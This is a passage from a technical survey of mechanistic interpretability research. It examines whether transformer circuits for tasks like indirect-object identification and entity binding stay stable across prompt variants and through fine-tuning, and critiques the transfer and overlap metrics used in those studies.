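The model did worse on the variants, though it still preferred the right name on about 89% of DoubleIO prompts, while the circuit's performance hardly dropped. The high score of 2.59 therefore means that the circuit no longer describes the model.

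Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the scoring procedure and called it "S2 hacking", after the second mention of the subject, John. On ordinary prompts only John's name is repeated, so the original circuit includes paths into the duplicate token heads only from his second mention. On DoubleIO prompts, ablating every other path removes the repetition of "Mary" before the heads can detect it, so the circuit suppresses "John" as usual. The full model receives both repetitions, and one of its S-inhibition heads, 8.6, attends about equally to both, whereas in the isolated circuit the same head attends mostly to "John".

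To find out how the model handles the variants, they repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found that the same 26 heads mattered. The DoubleIO circuit keeps all 110 original edges and adds ten that carry information from Mary's second mention, and the TripleIO circuit adds another ten for her third. The added edges make the circuits worse at the task, as they should, because the original circuit outperformed the full model on both variants. On TripleIO the logit difference falls from 3.17 to 0.97, much closer to the model's 1.23. On DoubleIO the match improves only slightly, from 0.60 above the model to 0.50 below it.

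We only partly understand how the model chooses between two repeated names. Two other S-inhibition heads favour "John" even in the full model, which helps explain its correct answers. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first, and head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first. So GPT-2 small reuses the same components with extra inputs on these prompts, but the evidence covers only one small model and two closely related variants.

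### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai and colleagues ran a much broader test on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Besides IOI, they used addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list) and entity binding, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and ends with a question about what one of the boxes contains. They wrote 32 variants of these tasks: 7 of IOI, 17 of entity binding, 5 of addition and 3 of sequence completion. Each variant changes the prompt's complexity (three names instead of two), its syntax (active or passive voice, or which box the question is about) or its domain (letters instead of names).

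For each variant, they found a circuit by running EAP-IG on 600 prompts and keeping the top 5% of edges, then tested it on 200 other prompts. Next, they compared variants that differ in a single respect. They measured transfer by the shortfall described earlier, which is how far a circuit from another variant scores below the local circuit (the one found on the variant being tested). Both circuits are tested on the same prompts, so a shortfall can't arise just because a variant is hard.

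A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. To set each variant's floor, they resampled its test prompts twice, scored its own circuit on both samples and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences. The floor for a pair is the larger of its two variants' floors. The variants' floors ranged from 0.013 to 0.219, with a median of 0.056. They had 136 pairs after leaving out tasks that a model performs badly and one pair with very unstable scores.

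| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The most severe failure is also in entity binding. With eight boxes in the prompt, the Qwen circuit for questions about the first box scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on eighth-box questions scores 0.93. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on first-box questions, but the full results put that at 0.80.) Transfer and edge overlap both decrease as the positions get further apart. Edge overlap is between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

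The eighth-box circuit, by contrast, passes the test on questions about the first box. Rai and colleagues suggest that when a circuit passes in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct but overlap. They treat only failure in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

### Which failures are convincing?

Some one-way failures reflect the quality of the circuits more than the model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from IOI prompts that name the recipient first scores 0.59 on those prompts and only slightly less, 0.52, on prompts that name the giver first. But the local circuit for giver-first prompts scores 0.85, so the transfer counts as a failure under the rule. The noise floor doesn't account for this kind of difference because it reflects the choice of test prompts, not the variation between repeated searches.

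The rule can also count a shortfall as a failure when it is too small to matter. On addition, no circuit falls short of the local one by more than about 0.03, but the noise floors are so low that two pairs still count as one-way. With an equivalence margin of 0.10, like the one in the protocol's worked example, every addition circuit would count as transferring.

The test also counts only shortfalls against a circuit, although the ideal score is 1. The eighth-box circuit therefore passes on first-box questions with a score of 1.22, well above the full model. The IOI circuit's score of 2.59 on TripleIO would also have passed this test.

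For this reason, the seven pairs that fail in both directions deserve a closer look: names against letters in all three models, three names against an inserted sentence in Llama, and three pairs of box positions, one in Llama and two in Qwen. Four of them have shortfalls above 0.10 in both directions. One of these is doubtful because, on third-box questions in Qwen, the eighth-box circuit scores 0.96 and the local circuit 1.08, so the eighth-box circuit is closer to the full model even though it counts as failing. The other three are names against letters in GPT-2 small and Llama, and the first box against the eighth in Llama. In the last case, the two circuits score 0.52 and 0.79 on each other's prompts, compared with 0.91 and 0.97 for the local circuits.

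One IOI variant has the same form as DoubleIO. In GPT-2 small, the ordinary two-name circuit transfers to it, scoring 0.61 against 0.56 for the local circuit. In Llama it doesn't transfer, scoring 0.83 against the local circuit's 0.98. Neither score shows the inflation that Nainani and colleagues found, probably because the edges in this study apply at every token position, so ablation can't cut off one mention of a name while leaving another connected.

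Edge overlap would have been a poor predictor of whether circuits transfer. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way. Circuits from two halves of the same variant reached only 0.58.

High overlap can also come from parts that the model uses for nearly everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, in five models. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of the heads and MLP blocks in a prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task, but a median of only 3.9% of the neurons in a prompt's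 circuit recurred this often. Finding the same heads and blocks on two kinds of prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model solves both in the same way.

### Two mechanisms in one faithful circuit

If prompts for one task can call on different mechanisms, a search over a mixed set of prompts might merge them. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing tasks that they already knew to need different circuits. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

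| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The edges suggest that more than one mechanism handles the two tasks, although the bottom row alone could be taken as evidence for a single mechanism. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

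The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on 30% IOI and 70% sequence-completion prompts reached 88% of the IOI circuit's own faithfulness on IOI. The effect appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with the cruder EAP. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit worked for addition (0.71) but barely for entity binding (0.08). High faithfulness therefore doesn't rule out a mixture, though not every mixture produces a highly faithful circuit.

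They address this by grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. The version they tried scores every edge on every prompt, keeps the edges that account for 99% of each prompt's total score, compresses the result to 20 numbers and clusters the prompts by similarity. An ordinary search then finds one circuit per cluster.

The clustering separated different tasks perfectly. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that fail in both directions. In those pairs, 100% of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell in clusters dominated by one variant. The cluster circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groupings produced such a division in two pairs. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Within tasks, the method also relied on being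 given the number of variants. Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to match it after an automatic criterion had split the prompts too finely.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. The method starts from a head that attends to a particular token and identifies which earlier components caused it to do so. A head's weights make it sensitive to certain directions in the residual stream. The method calculates how much each earlier component wrote along each of these directions, then removes the largest contributions until the head's attention to the token would fall below a threshold. The removed contributions are called "signals", and the method repeats the process for the heads that wrote them.

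The resulting IOI circuits formed distinct clusters, which depended mainly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on finer details of wording in Pythia-160M. The same head received different signals in different clusters. When Franco and colleagues posed the task in four languages, the model reused components across languages but often sent language-specific signals between them, a difference that comparing only heads and edges would miss.

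### Do instructions and examples evoke the same representation of a task?

A user can ask for a country's capital with an instruction or by giving a few examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the two using function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had introduced in 2024. Building one takes three steps:

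1. Record each attention head's average output on prompts that convey the task.
2. Insert that average into prompts that convey nothing useful, such as examples with shuffled answers, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Add together the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects.

Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task even when nothing in the prompt identifies it. In the best models, vectors derived from instructions raised accuracy on questions presented alone from below 20% to above 50%.

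Instructions and examples mostly picked out different heads. Across about 50 tasks, they shared 7 of their top 20 heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. This is still far above chance, because two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, but adding the same vector twice sometimes worked just as well, so the gain doesn't prove that the two vectors carry different information. Davidson and colleagues also point out that failing to find a common representation can't show that none exists.

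Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for a different kind of head and did find overlap between prompts that use an instruction and prompts that use examples. They translated each head's output into the vocabulary words it most favours and picked out the heads whose words name the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.25 favours words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital, with either style of prompt. It favours "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of these "lexical task heads" were common to both styles.

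Patching supports the idea that the heads do the same job in both prompt styles. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average outputs from either style and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Both sources raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not. The heads recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks most of the mechanism must lie elsewhere.

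These two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer, whereas Yang and colleagues selected heads whose output describes the task, a method that excludes any head representing the task in another form. A model can have some heads that name the task across prompt styles and others that are specific to one style.

Yang and colleagues also found that lexical task heads tended to respond more weakly on prompts that the model got wrong, and that strengthening the heads' output corrected some of the errors. In these cases, rewording a prompt seems to change how strongly a mechanism operates rather than which mechanism the model uses.

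#### Stable representations and stable causes

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms, using open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They built function vectors from the heads with the largest causal effects, and "concept vectors" from the heads whose outputs were most similar for prompts about the same relation, whatever the format.

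In each of four models, the two methods shared at most 4 of their top 20 heads. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors were much more consistent across formats, but had smaller effects in the format they came from.

One test used a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". The researchers tried to steer Llama-3.1-70B towards the English antonym, "sweet". The function vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French examples promoted pieces of French words instead, and the one from multiple-choice questions promoted an opening bracket. Concept vectors from the English, French and multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively.

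This is consistent with the idea behind ICP, that invariance is a sign of causation, because ICP requires only the relation between causes and outcome to be stable. The causes themselves may take any values. The function-vector heads fit that description reasonably well. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, the same heads again had the largest effects, although their outputs differed greatly between formats. A researcher who looked only for activations that stay the same across prompts would have missed these heads.

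### What stays the same under paraphrase

Paraphrases are a gentler change than a new format. The swaps in *Invariant Features in Language Models* depend on first separating directions that track meaning from directions that track wording. For a question about France's official language, the researchers collected rewordings and questions with other meanings, such as one about France's currency. They then looked for directions v with a high ratio

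λ(v) = (variation along v when the meaning changes) / (variation along v when only the wording changes)

They did this for 1,400 groups of sentences in nine models, swapping only the part of the activation that lies along the top directions. They measured the outcome with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 for swaps between paraphrases, 0.34 to 0.43 for related questions with different meanings, and about 0.98 for unrelated ones.

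The figure for paraphrases is low partly because the method chooses directions along which paraphrases differ little, so swapping that part of the activation hardly alters it. The researchers also tested paraphrases they had not used to find the directions, which shows that the stability extends to new wordings. But the remainder of the activation seems to carry some meaning too, since swapping it between paraphrases also changed the output. Each group of sentences has its own set of directions, so the study provides no single "meaning" feature to track across topics.

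### Choosing environments

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges of copying circuits changed with how common the words were, but as far as they could tell, what the circuits do stayed the same. The circuits that Rai and colleagues found often fell short when position, syntax or complexity changed. A plausible reason for the difference is that copying works the same way for any word, whereas the model may need one method to answer a question about the first box and another for the eighth.

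Some of the contrast comes from different ways of counting. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for common words did markedly worse on rarer words than circuits for rarer words did on common words. Under the shortfall rule, this might well have counted as one-way transfer.

It is also hard to tell from the prompts alone which changes will stop a circuit from transferring. Replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y" caused failures in both directions in all three models, although it looks like a change of vocabulary. The replacement also repeats the word "Person" several times, which may interfere with the detection of repeated names. In sequence completion, every circuit transferred to longer patterns, although lengthening the pattern seems like a more serious change.

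A test of stability should therefore vary the structure of the prompts as well as their vocabulary, for example by changing the order of names, the position of the answer and the number of candidates. A circuit can score too high as well as too low, so the test should also count a score well above 1 as a failure.

Clusters based on edge scores can suggest which properties to vary, but they are risky to use as environments for ICP. The scores depend on the model's output, so splitting by them means splitting by an effect of the target. It is safer to use the clusters to form a hypothesis, such as "name order matters", and then sort new prompts by name order.

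Each environment also needs its own score, especially in a study of fine-tuning. Suppose a circuit combines two mechanisms, each handling half of the prompts, and scores 0.90 on both halves. If fine-tuning replaces one mechanism, the scores might become 0.90 and 0.30. Someone who saw only the average of 0.60 could conclude that the circuit had weakened on all prompts, when one of its mechanisms was intact. The mix of prompts must also stay the same before and after training. If the affected prompts rose from 50% to 80% of the total, the average would fall to 0.42 with no further change in the model.

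## Does fine-tuning keep the circuits a model already has?

Fine-tuning, unlike a new prompt, can remove a component's function or give it a new one. The first studies, in 2023 and 2024, mostly found that fine-tuned models reuse their original circuits, but a 2025 study of arithmetic found that the connections inside circuits change a great deal. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things.

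### A thin wrapper over an old skill

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers whose abilities the researchers knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count how often a given letter (a, b or c) occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b's.

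They varied the share of the model's earlier counting examples that involved b, from 0.1% to 30%, and whether the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut. In runs with the shortcut, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could count the a's and add one.

Models with little practice took the shortcut. They did well only on test strings where it held, and they soon stopped giving correct answers when asked to count a's. But the old skill was still there:

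- Removing between 5 and 15 neurons, chosen because they stood in the way of counting a's, brought the skill back and damaged the new one.
- A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the model's intermediate layers.
- When Jain and colleagues trained the model to count a's again, it reached perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps. Models with more practice on b needed only 100 to 1,000. A comparison model that had originally learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

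Some researchers call the part that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper". If the original model computes f(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where the wrapper g is a small change such as adding one.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took models that write short children's stories, trained them to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. In one version, the share of stories with a twist had fallen to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen twists in pre-training. After 30 steps of retraining it was 56%, against 31% for the comparison model, but after 3,000 steps the comparison model had caught up. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. It dropped within 30 to 300 steps in the models that had once written twists, and it never got as low in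 the comparison models.

Fine-tuning did not always preserve the old skill. Most of these results come from fine-tuning with a learning rate one hundredth of the pre-training average. When the rate was one tenth of that average, the probes sometimes did worse. In the Tracr model, attention moved away from the old letter only when the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut.

Jain and colleagues also use a lenient test for whether a capability survives fine-tuning. They count a model as having the capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer. A circuit must also affect the output, so a capability can pass this test even when the circuit that used it no longer works.

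### Old circuits in improved models

Fine-tuning can also improve a skill that it never directly trains. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a seven-box version of the entity-binding task, which they call entity tracking. They compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was trained on users' conversations, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic. Goat's training used LoRA, while FLoat's could change every weight.

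Using path patching, they found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B, counting a head separately at each token position where it acts. They left all the MLP blocks in place. The circuit has four groups:

1. *Structure readers* act at the earlier mention of the box's label and collect information about that part of the list.
2. *Position detectors* act at the label in the question and work out where in the list the answer is.
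3. *Position transmitters* carry this position to the last token.
4. *Value fetchers* use the position to attend to the right object, and copy its name.

To check that the middle groups carry a position rather than a name, Prakash and colleagues patched activations between prompts with different boxes and objects. When they took these heads' outputs from a prompt asking about the third box and inserted them into a run on another prompt, the model tended to answer with the third object in the second prompt's list. The same heads performed the same functions in all four models. Prakash and colleagues could not establish what the structure readers contribute and named them after their attention patterns.

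They also searched for a new circuit in each arithmetic model. The table gives the accuracy of the full models, of Llama's circuit and of Goat's circuit. Guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14.

| Model | Full model | Llama's circuit (72 heads) | Goat's circuit (175 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
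| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

When the circuit found in Llama is run on its own inside each fine-tuned model, it keeps 97% of the full model's accuracy in Vicuna, 89% in Goat and 88% in FLoat. Random circuits of the same size score almost zero. In Goat and FLoat, the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the circuit alone is more accurate than the full original Llama.

These are nearly the four scores that the protocol requires. In Goat, the old circuit's faithfulness is 0.10 lower than the new one's, and the new circuit works in both models. Prakash and colleagues therefore conclude that fine-tuning added heads to an existing circuit, making the new circuit approximately a superset of the old one.

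The evidence that fine-tuning added heads is weaker than it looks. Path patching ranks heads but sets no cutoff, so the researchers chose to start with 90 for Llama and 200 for Goat. Pruning reduced these to 72 and 175, so some of the difference in size comes from the starting numbers. Llama also reaches an accuracy of 0.77 when it uses only the heads in Goat's circuit, well above the full model's 0.66. Some of the "added" heads may already have helped with the task before fine-tuning, and the circuit probably leaves out heads that lowered accuracy.

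Most, but not all, of the old circuit's heads recur in the new one. Across the four groups, 54 of Llama's 72 heads recur in Goat's circuit, and the total is the same for FLoat. About four would recur by chance. The Jaccard similarity is only 0.28, but because the circuits differ in size, it could not exceed 0.41 even if every old head had recurred.

#### Patching between models

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced *cross-model activation patching*. Ordinary patching uses one model and two prompts, while this method uses two models and one prompt:

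1. Run the tuned model on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run the starting model on the same prompt, but overwrite the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Let the starting model compute everything else with its own weights.
4. Repeat this over many prompts and see whether its accuracy rises.

Patching the value fetchers' activations from Goat and FLoat into Llama raised its accuracy to match theirs. Patching the position transmitters' activations also helped considerably. These results are evidence that fine-tuning left the geometry of the representations much the same, because patching could easily have failed if the tuned models represented the same information along different directions.

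The value fetchers act last, so their outputs already include the benefit of any earlier improvement. This result therefore doesn't show that most of the improvement happened in the value fetchers, and the gain from the position transmitters suggests that at least some of it happened earlier. Patching only the value fetchers' attention patterns, or only the information they copy, would help separate improvements in the value fetchers from earlier ones.

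#### More training on a task the model can already do

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data). They traced a new circuit at each stage and ran the original 26-head circuit in the tuned model. They report the difference between the two circuits' scores, which they attribute to added heads. Subtracting this difference from the new circuit's score gives the original circuit's score.

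| Epochs | Full model's logit difference | New circuit | Original circuit | Original circuit's share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | | 3.10 | 87% |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.02 | 79% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.30 | 80% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.78 | 89% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.08 | 98% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.24 | 98% |

The original circuit explains slightly less of the model's behavior early in fine-tuning, then more than it did before fine-tuning. The new circuits keep growing, from 1.92% of the model to 2.68%, but by the end the added heads contribute only 0.41 to a logit difference of nearly 27. Most of the increase in logit difference therefore comes from the original heads.

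Fine-tuning can strengthen the heads a model already has, which Chhabra and colleagues call amplification. Head 9.9, a name mover, attends less to the giver's name after tuning and writes the recipient's name more strongly. Head 10.10 changes from a backup to a regular name mover, and its direct effect on the logit difference rises from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers, which work against the correct answer, also grow stronger. When the researchers copied attention patterns from the tuned model into the original, the original heads performed their functions better.

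GPT-2 small already answered 99% of IOI sentences correctly, so fine-tuning could do little more than increase its confidence. The result is good evidence that further training on a task strengthens a circuit that already works, but it doesn't show how a model acquires an ability it lacks.

### The same heads can learn to do the opposite

Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with wrong endings. One dataset replaced the recipient's name with a random name, so that Mark gave flowers to Stephanie, who appears nowhere else in the sentence. After three epochs, the model still ranked "Mary" first on a test prompt, but only narrowly, with a logit of 21.70 compared to 21.40 for "Elizabeth". Someone who checked only the top answer would have missed that the name movers could no longer copy the recipient's name and that the S-inhibition heads were suppressing both names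 instead of one.

In another dataset the giver's name replaced the recipient's, so that Mark gave flowers to Mark. Five epochs took the average logit difference from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now copied the giver's name. The negative name movers had also switched, and were suppressing the giver instead of the recipient. Disabling the S-inhibition heads no longer made much difference. (A third dataset, in which someone else gives the flowers, had no noticeable effect on the circuit.)

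Chhabra and colleagues emphasise that the damage was local. When they patched attention patterns from the corrupted model into the original one, the heads with the largest effects were mostly those of the IOI circuit, with exceptions such as head 8.11, which had started to copy the giver's name. The local change still mattered a great deal, because the name movers were now doing the opposite of what they did before. Yet the lists of heads before and after training would look similar, and an overlap score could suggest that the mechanism was stable.

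Retraining on correct sentences for three to five epochs restored the original behaviour and a circuit much like the original. The newly traced circuits reproduced 95% and 96% of the retrained models' performance. The pattern was similar for the greater-than task. Training on wrong years made the MLP blocks that had favoured later years favour earlier ones, and retraining reversed this.

This study had no comparison model, so its results don't establish that the old IOI mechanism was only hidden, as in the counting experiments. The corrupted models may instead have relearned the task, starting from the surviving heads. This is plausible because three epochs on the same correct sentences are enough to triple the logit difference of an undamaged GPT-2 small.

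### The steps stay while the heads change

Heads can also swap roles while the task stays the same. One example is the IOI head in Pythia-160M that lost its function partway through pre-training. Tigges and colleagues found another in the greater-than task, which relies on *successor heads*. These respond to an item in a sequence, such as a number or a day of the week, by promoting the next one. Head 5.9 lost this function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it.

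Tigges and colleagues concluded that the IOI algorithm survived such changes because the importance of each step stayed steady. They measured this at many checkpoints in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, first identifying the heads that currently did each job. For each step they then calculated

importance = (effect of ablating the heads that do this job) / (effect of ablating all the components that could do it)

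The last step scored above 70% and the others generally above 50%. The researchers identified the heads again at each checkpoint, so one head could replace another without lowering the scores. Switching to an entirely different method should have lowered them. But a score of 50% leaves half the effect unexplained, so a partial change of method could have gone unnoticed.

Tigges and colleagues also compared the components in each checkpoint's circuit with those in earlier ones. Circuits were generally more stable in larger models. Some changed late in training, notably the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she". They used only 70 sentences to find each IOI circuit, so sampling error may explain some of the fluctuation.

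These results all come from pre-training, where the model sees the same mixture of text throughout. Tigges and colleagues say that they did not study fine-tuning. They show that a mechanism can persist over billions of tokens even when the components that implement it are replaced, but fine-tuning often changes the data abruptly.

### Learning arithmetic

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies chose tasks the starting model could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic problem that it mostly got wrong. These are its accuracies before training and after training with their largest standard LoRA setting:

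| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting, numbers up to 100 | 47% | 97% |
| Adding and subtracting, numbers up to 500 | 10% | 70% |
| Multiplying and dividing | 40% | 96% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 16% | 93% |
| Finding the least common multiple | 19% | 93% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32% | 99% |

They set aside 20% of the problems for finding and testing circuits. At the start and at ten later checkpoints, they ran EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges. They calculated faithfulness as

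faithfulness = (1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)) × 100%

where F(M) and F(C) are the scores of the full model and the circuit, on a measure based on KL divergence. It was above 80% for most tasks, both before and during training, and above 70% for all of them.

However, if a model is 10% accurate before fine-tuning, a circuit that faithfully reproduces its outputs gives mostly wrong answers. The original circuits for these tasks may therefore have contained little worth keeping.

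To measure how much the circuits changed, Wang, Hu and colleagues defined a change rate:

Δ_S = (1/n) Σ (Δs_{t→t+1} / S₀) × 100%, summed over t = 0, …, n − 1

Here S₀ is the number of edges in the first circuit, Δs is the number that changed between one checkpoint and the next, and n is the number of intervals. The same formula applies to nodes (the heads and MLP blocks). If a circuit begins with 1,000 edges and 300, 200 and 100 of them change over three intervals, the rate is 20%.

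Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the edges added or removed were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. Edges also changed more than nodes when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly creates new circuits by reconnecting existing components.

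#### Why edges would change more anyway

We should expect edges to change more than nodes even if the search results varied only by chance. A component stays in the circuit as long as the search keeps at least one of its edges. If a head has five edges in the circuit and each has an independent 30% chance of dropping out, the head has a 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, chance of losing all five. Pythia-1.4B has about 400 heads and MLP blocks, and 5% of its edges is more than 10,000, so many components will have far more than five.

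*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compared pairs of circuits for the same task, with no fine-tuning between them. Across six tasks, the pairs had a Jaccard similarity of 0.49 to 0.67 for nodes but only 0.04 to 0.06 for edges. Even the node figures are not impressive, because large circuits overlap by chance. The two IOI circuits contained 68% and 73% of all the nodes and had a similarity of 0.64, while random selections of those sizes would have a similarity of about 0.54.

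The change rate also counts both additions and removals, so an edge near the cutoff that drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next adds two changes, even though the circuit ends up as it began. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested how stable their circuits were when they altered 10% to 90% of the problems, and the circuits in both the starting and tuned models were much more stable than those in a randomly initialised model. But they did not measure the change rate between repeated searches on the same checkpoint, which would have given a noise floor for their main result.

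Other results suggest that the changes aren't all noise. They became smaller as training went on and accuracy levelled off. They also helped to predict where extra training capacity would be useful. When Wang, Hu and colleagues gave larger LoRA matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy averaged over five runs was 92.2% on number sequences and 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300. When they gave the larger matrices to five random layers instead, it was 81.7% and 77.5%. However, a simple rule such as "choose the middle layers" might also have worked.

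### Do the studies conflict?

The four studies of circuits differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Could the starting model do the task? | What the researchers compared | Did they test the old circuit in the later model? | Did they repeat the search on an unchanged model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Partly (66% correct) | Heads and their functions | Yes | No |
| Chhabra and colleagues | Yes (99%) | Heads and their functions | Yes | No |
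| Tigges and colleagues | Yes, once the circuit had formed | Components and steps of the algorithm | No | No |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Mostly not (10% to 47%) | Components and edges | No | No |

Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the starting model's ability. This is plausible, since a model that already has a working circuit can improve by strengthening it. The counting experiments support the idea. Jain and colleagues varied little except prior practice, and models with more practice on the new letter learned to count it properly, while those with less built on their ability to count a different letter. But nobody has made the same comparison with circuits in a language model. The disagreement could also come from the studies' methods or training data, since Prakash and colleagues traced heads with path patching in models trained on other material, while Wang, Hu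 and colleagues ranked edges with EAP-IG in models trained on the test task itself.

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the studies compared different units. Prakash and colleagues and Chhabra and colleagues compared lists of heads, which can stay the same while the edges between them change. All four studies, including the one on arithmetic, found that many components persist. As with changes of prompt, this overlap is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because circuits for different tasks can also share many components. In Gemma-2 models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found Jaccard similarities of 0.62 to 1.00 between the component-level circuits of different tasks, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical.

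The overlap can be much lower for smaller units, such as individual neurons. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) identified the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks in two models, before and after instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions). Only 8.5% to 29% of the neurons were the same, although the important neurons remained concentrated in the same layers.

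A model's circuits can also look well preserved or heavily rewired depending on how many edges are compared. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on prompts that contradict what the model has learned. For the ten highest-ranked edges, the Jaccard similarity was 0.67 in all three model families, meaning eight of the ten were the same. For the top 1,000, it was between 0.35 and 0.47.

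The effect of fine-tuning is better judged against the differences that arise within a single model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to pull the model's estimate towards it. Base and instruction-tuned models shared 64% to 66% of their top 5% of edges, while the circuits for low and high numbers within one model shared 66% to 71%. Instruction tuning changed the edges only slightly more than switching between low and high numbers did. Sharing 65% of edges is equivalent to a Jaccard similarity of 0.48, which falls within the range of averages, 0.30 to 0.66, that Rai and colleagues found for variants of the same task in an unchanged model, also using the top 5% of edges.

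The arithmetic circuits may still have changed, but edge changes alone can't establish whether they did. The missing test, described in the protocol, is to run the starting model's arithmetic circuit in the tuned model and compare its score with the new circuit's.

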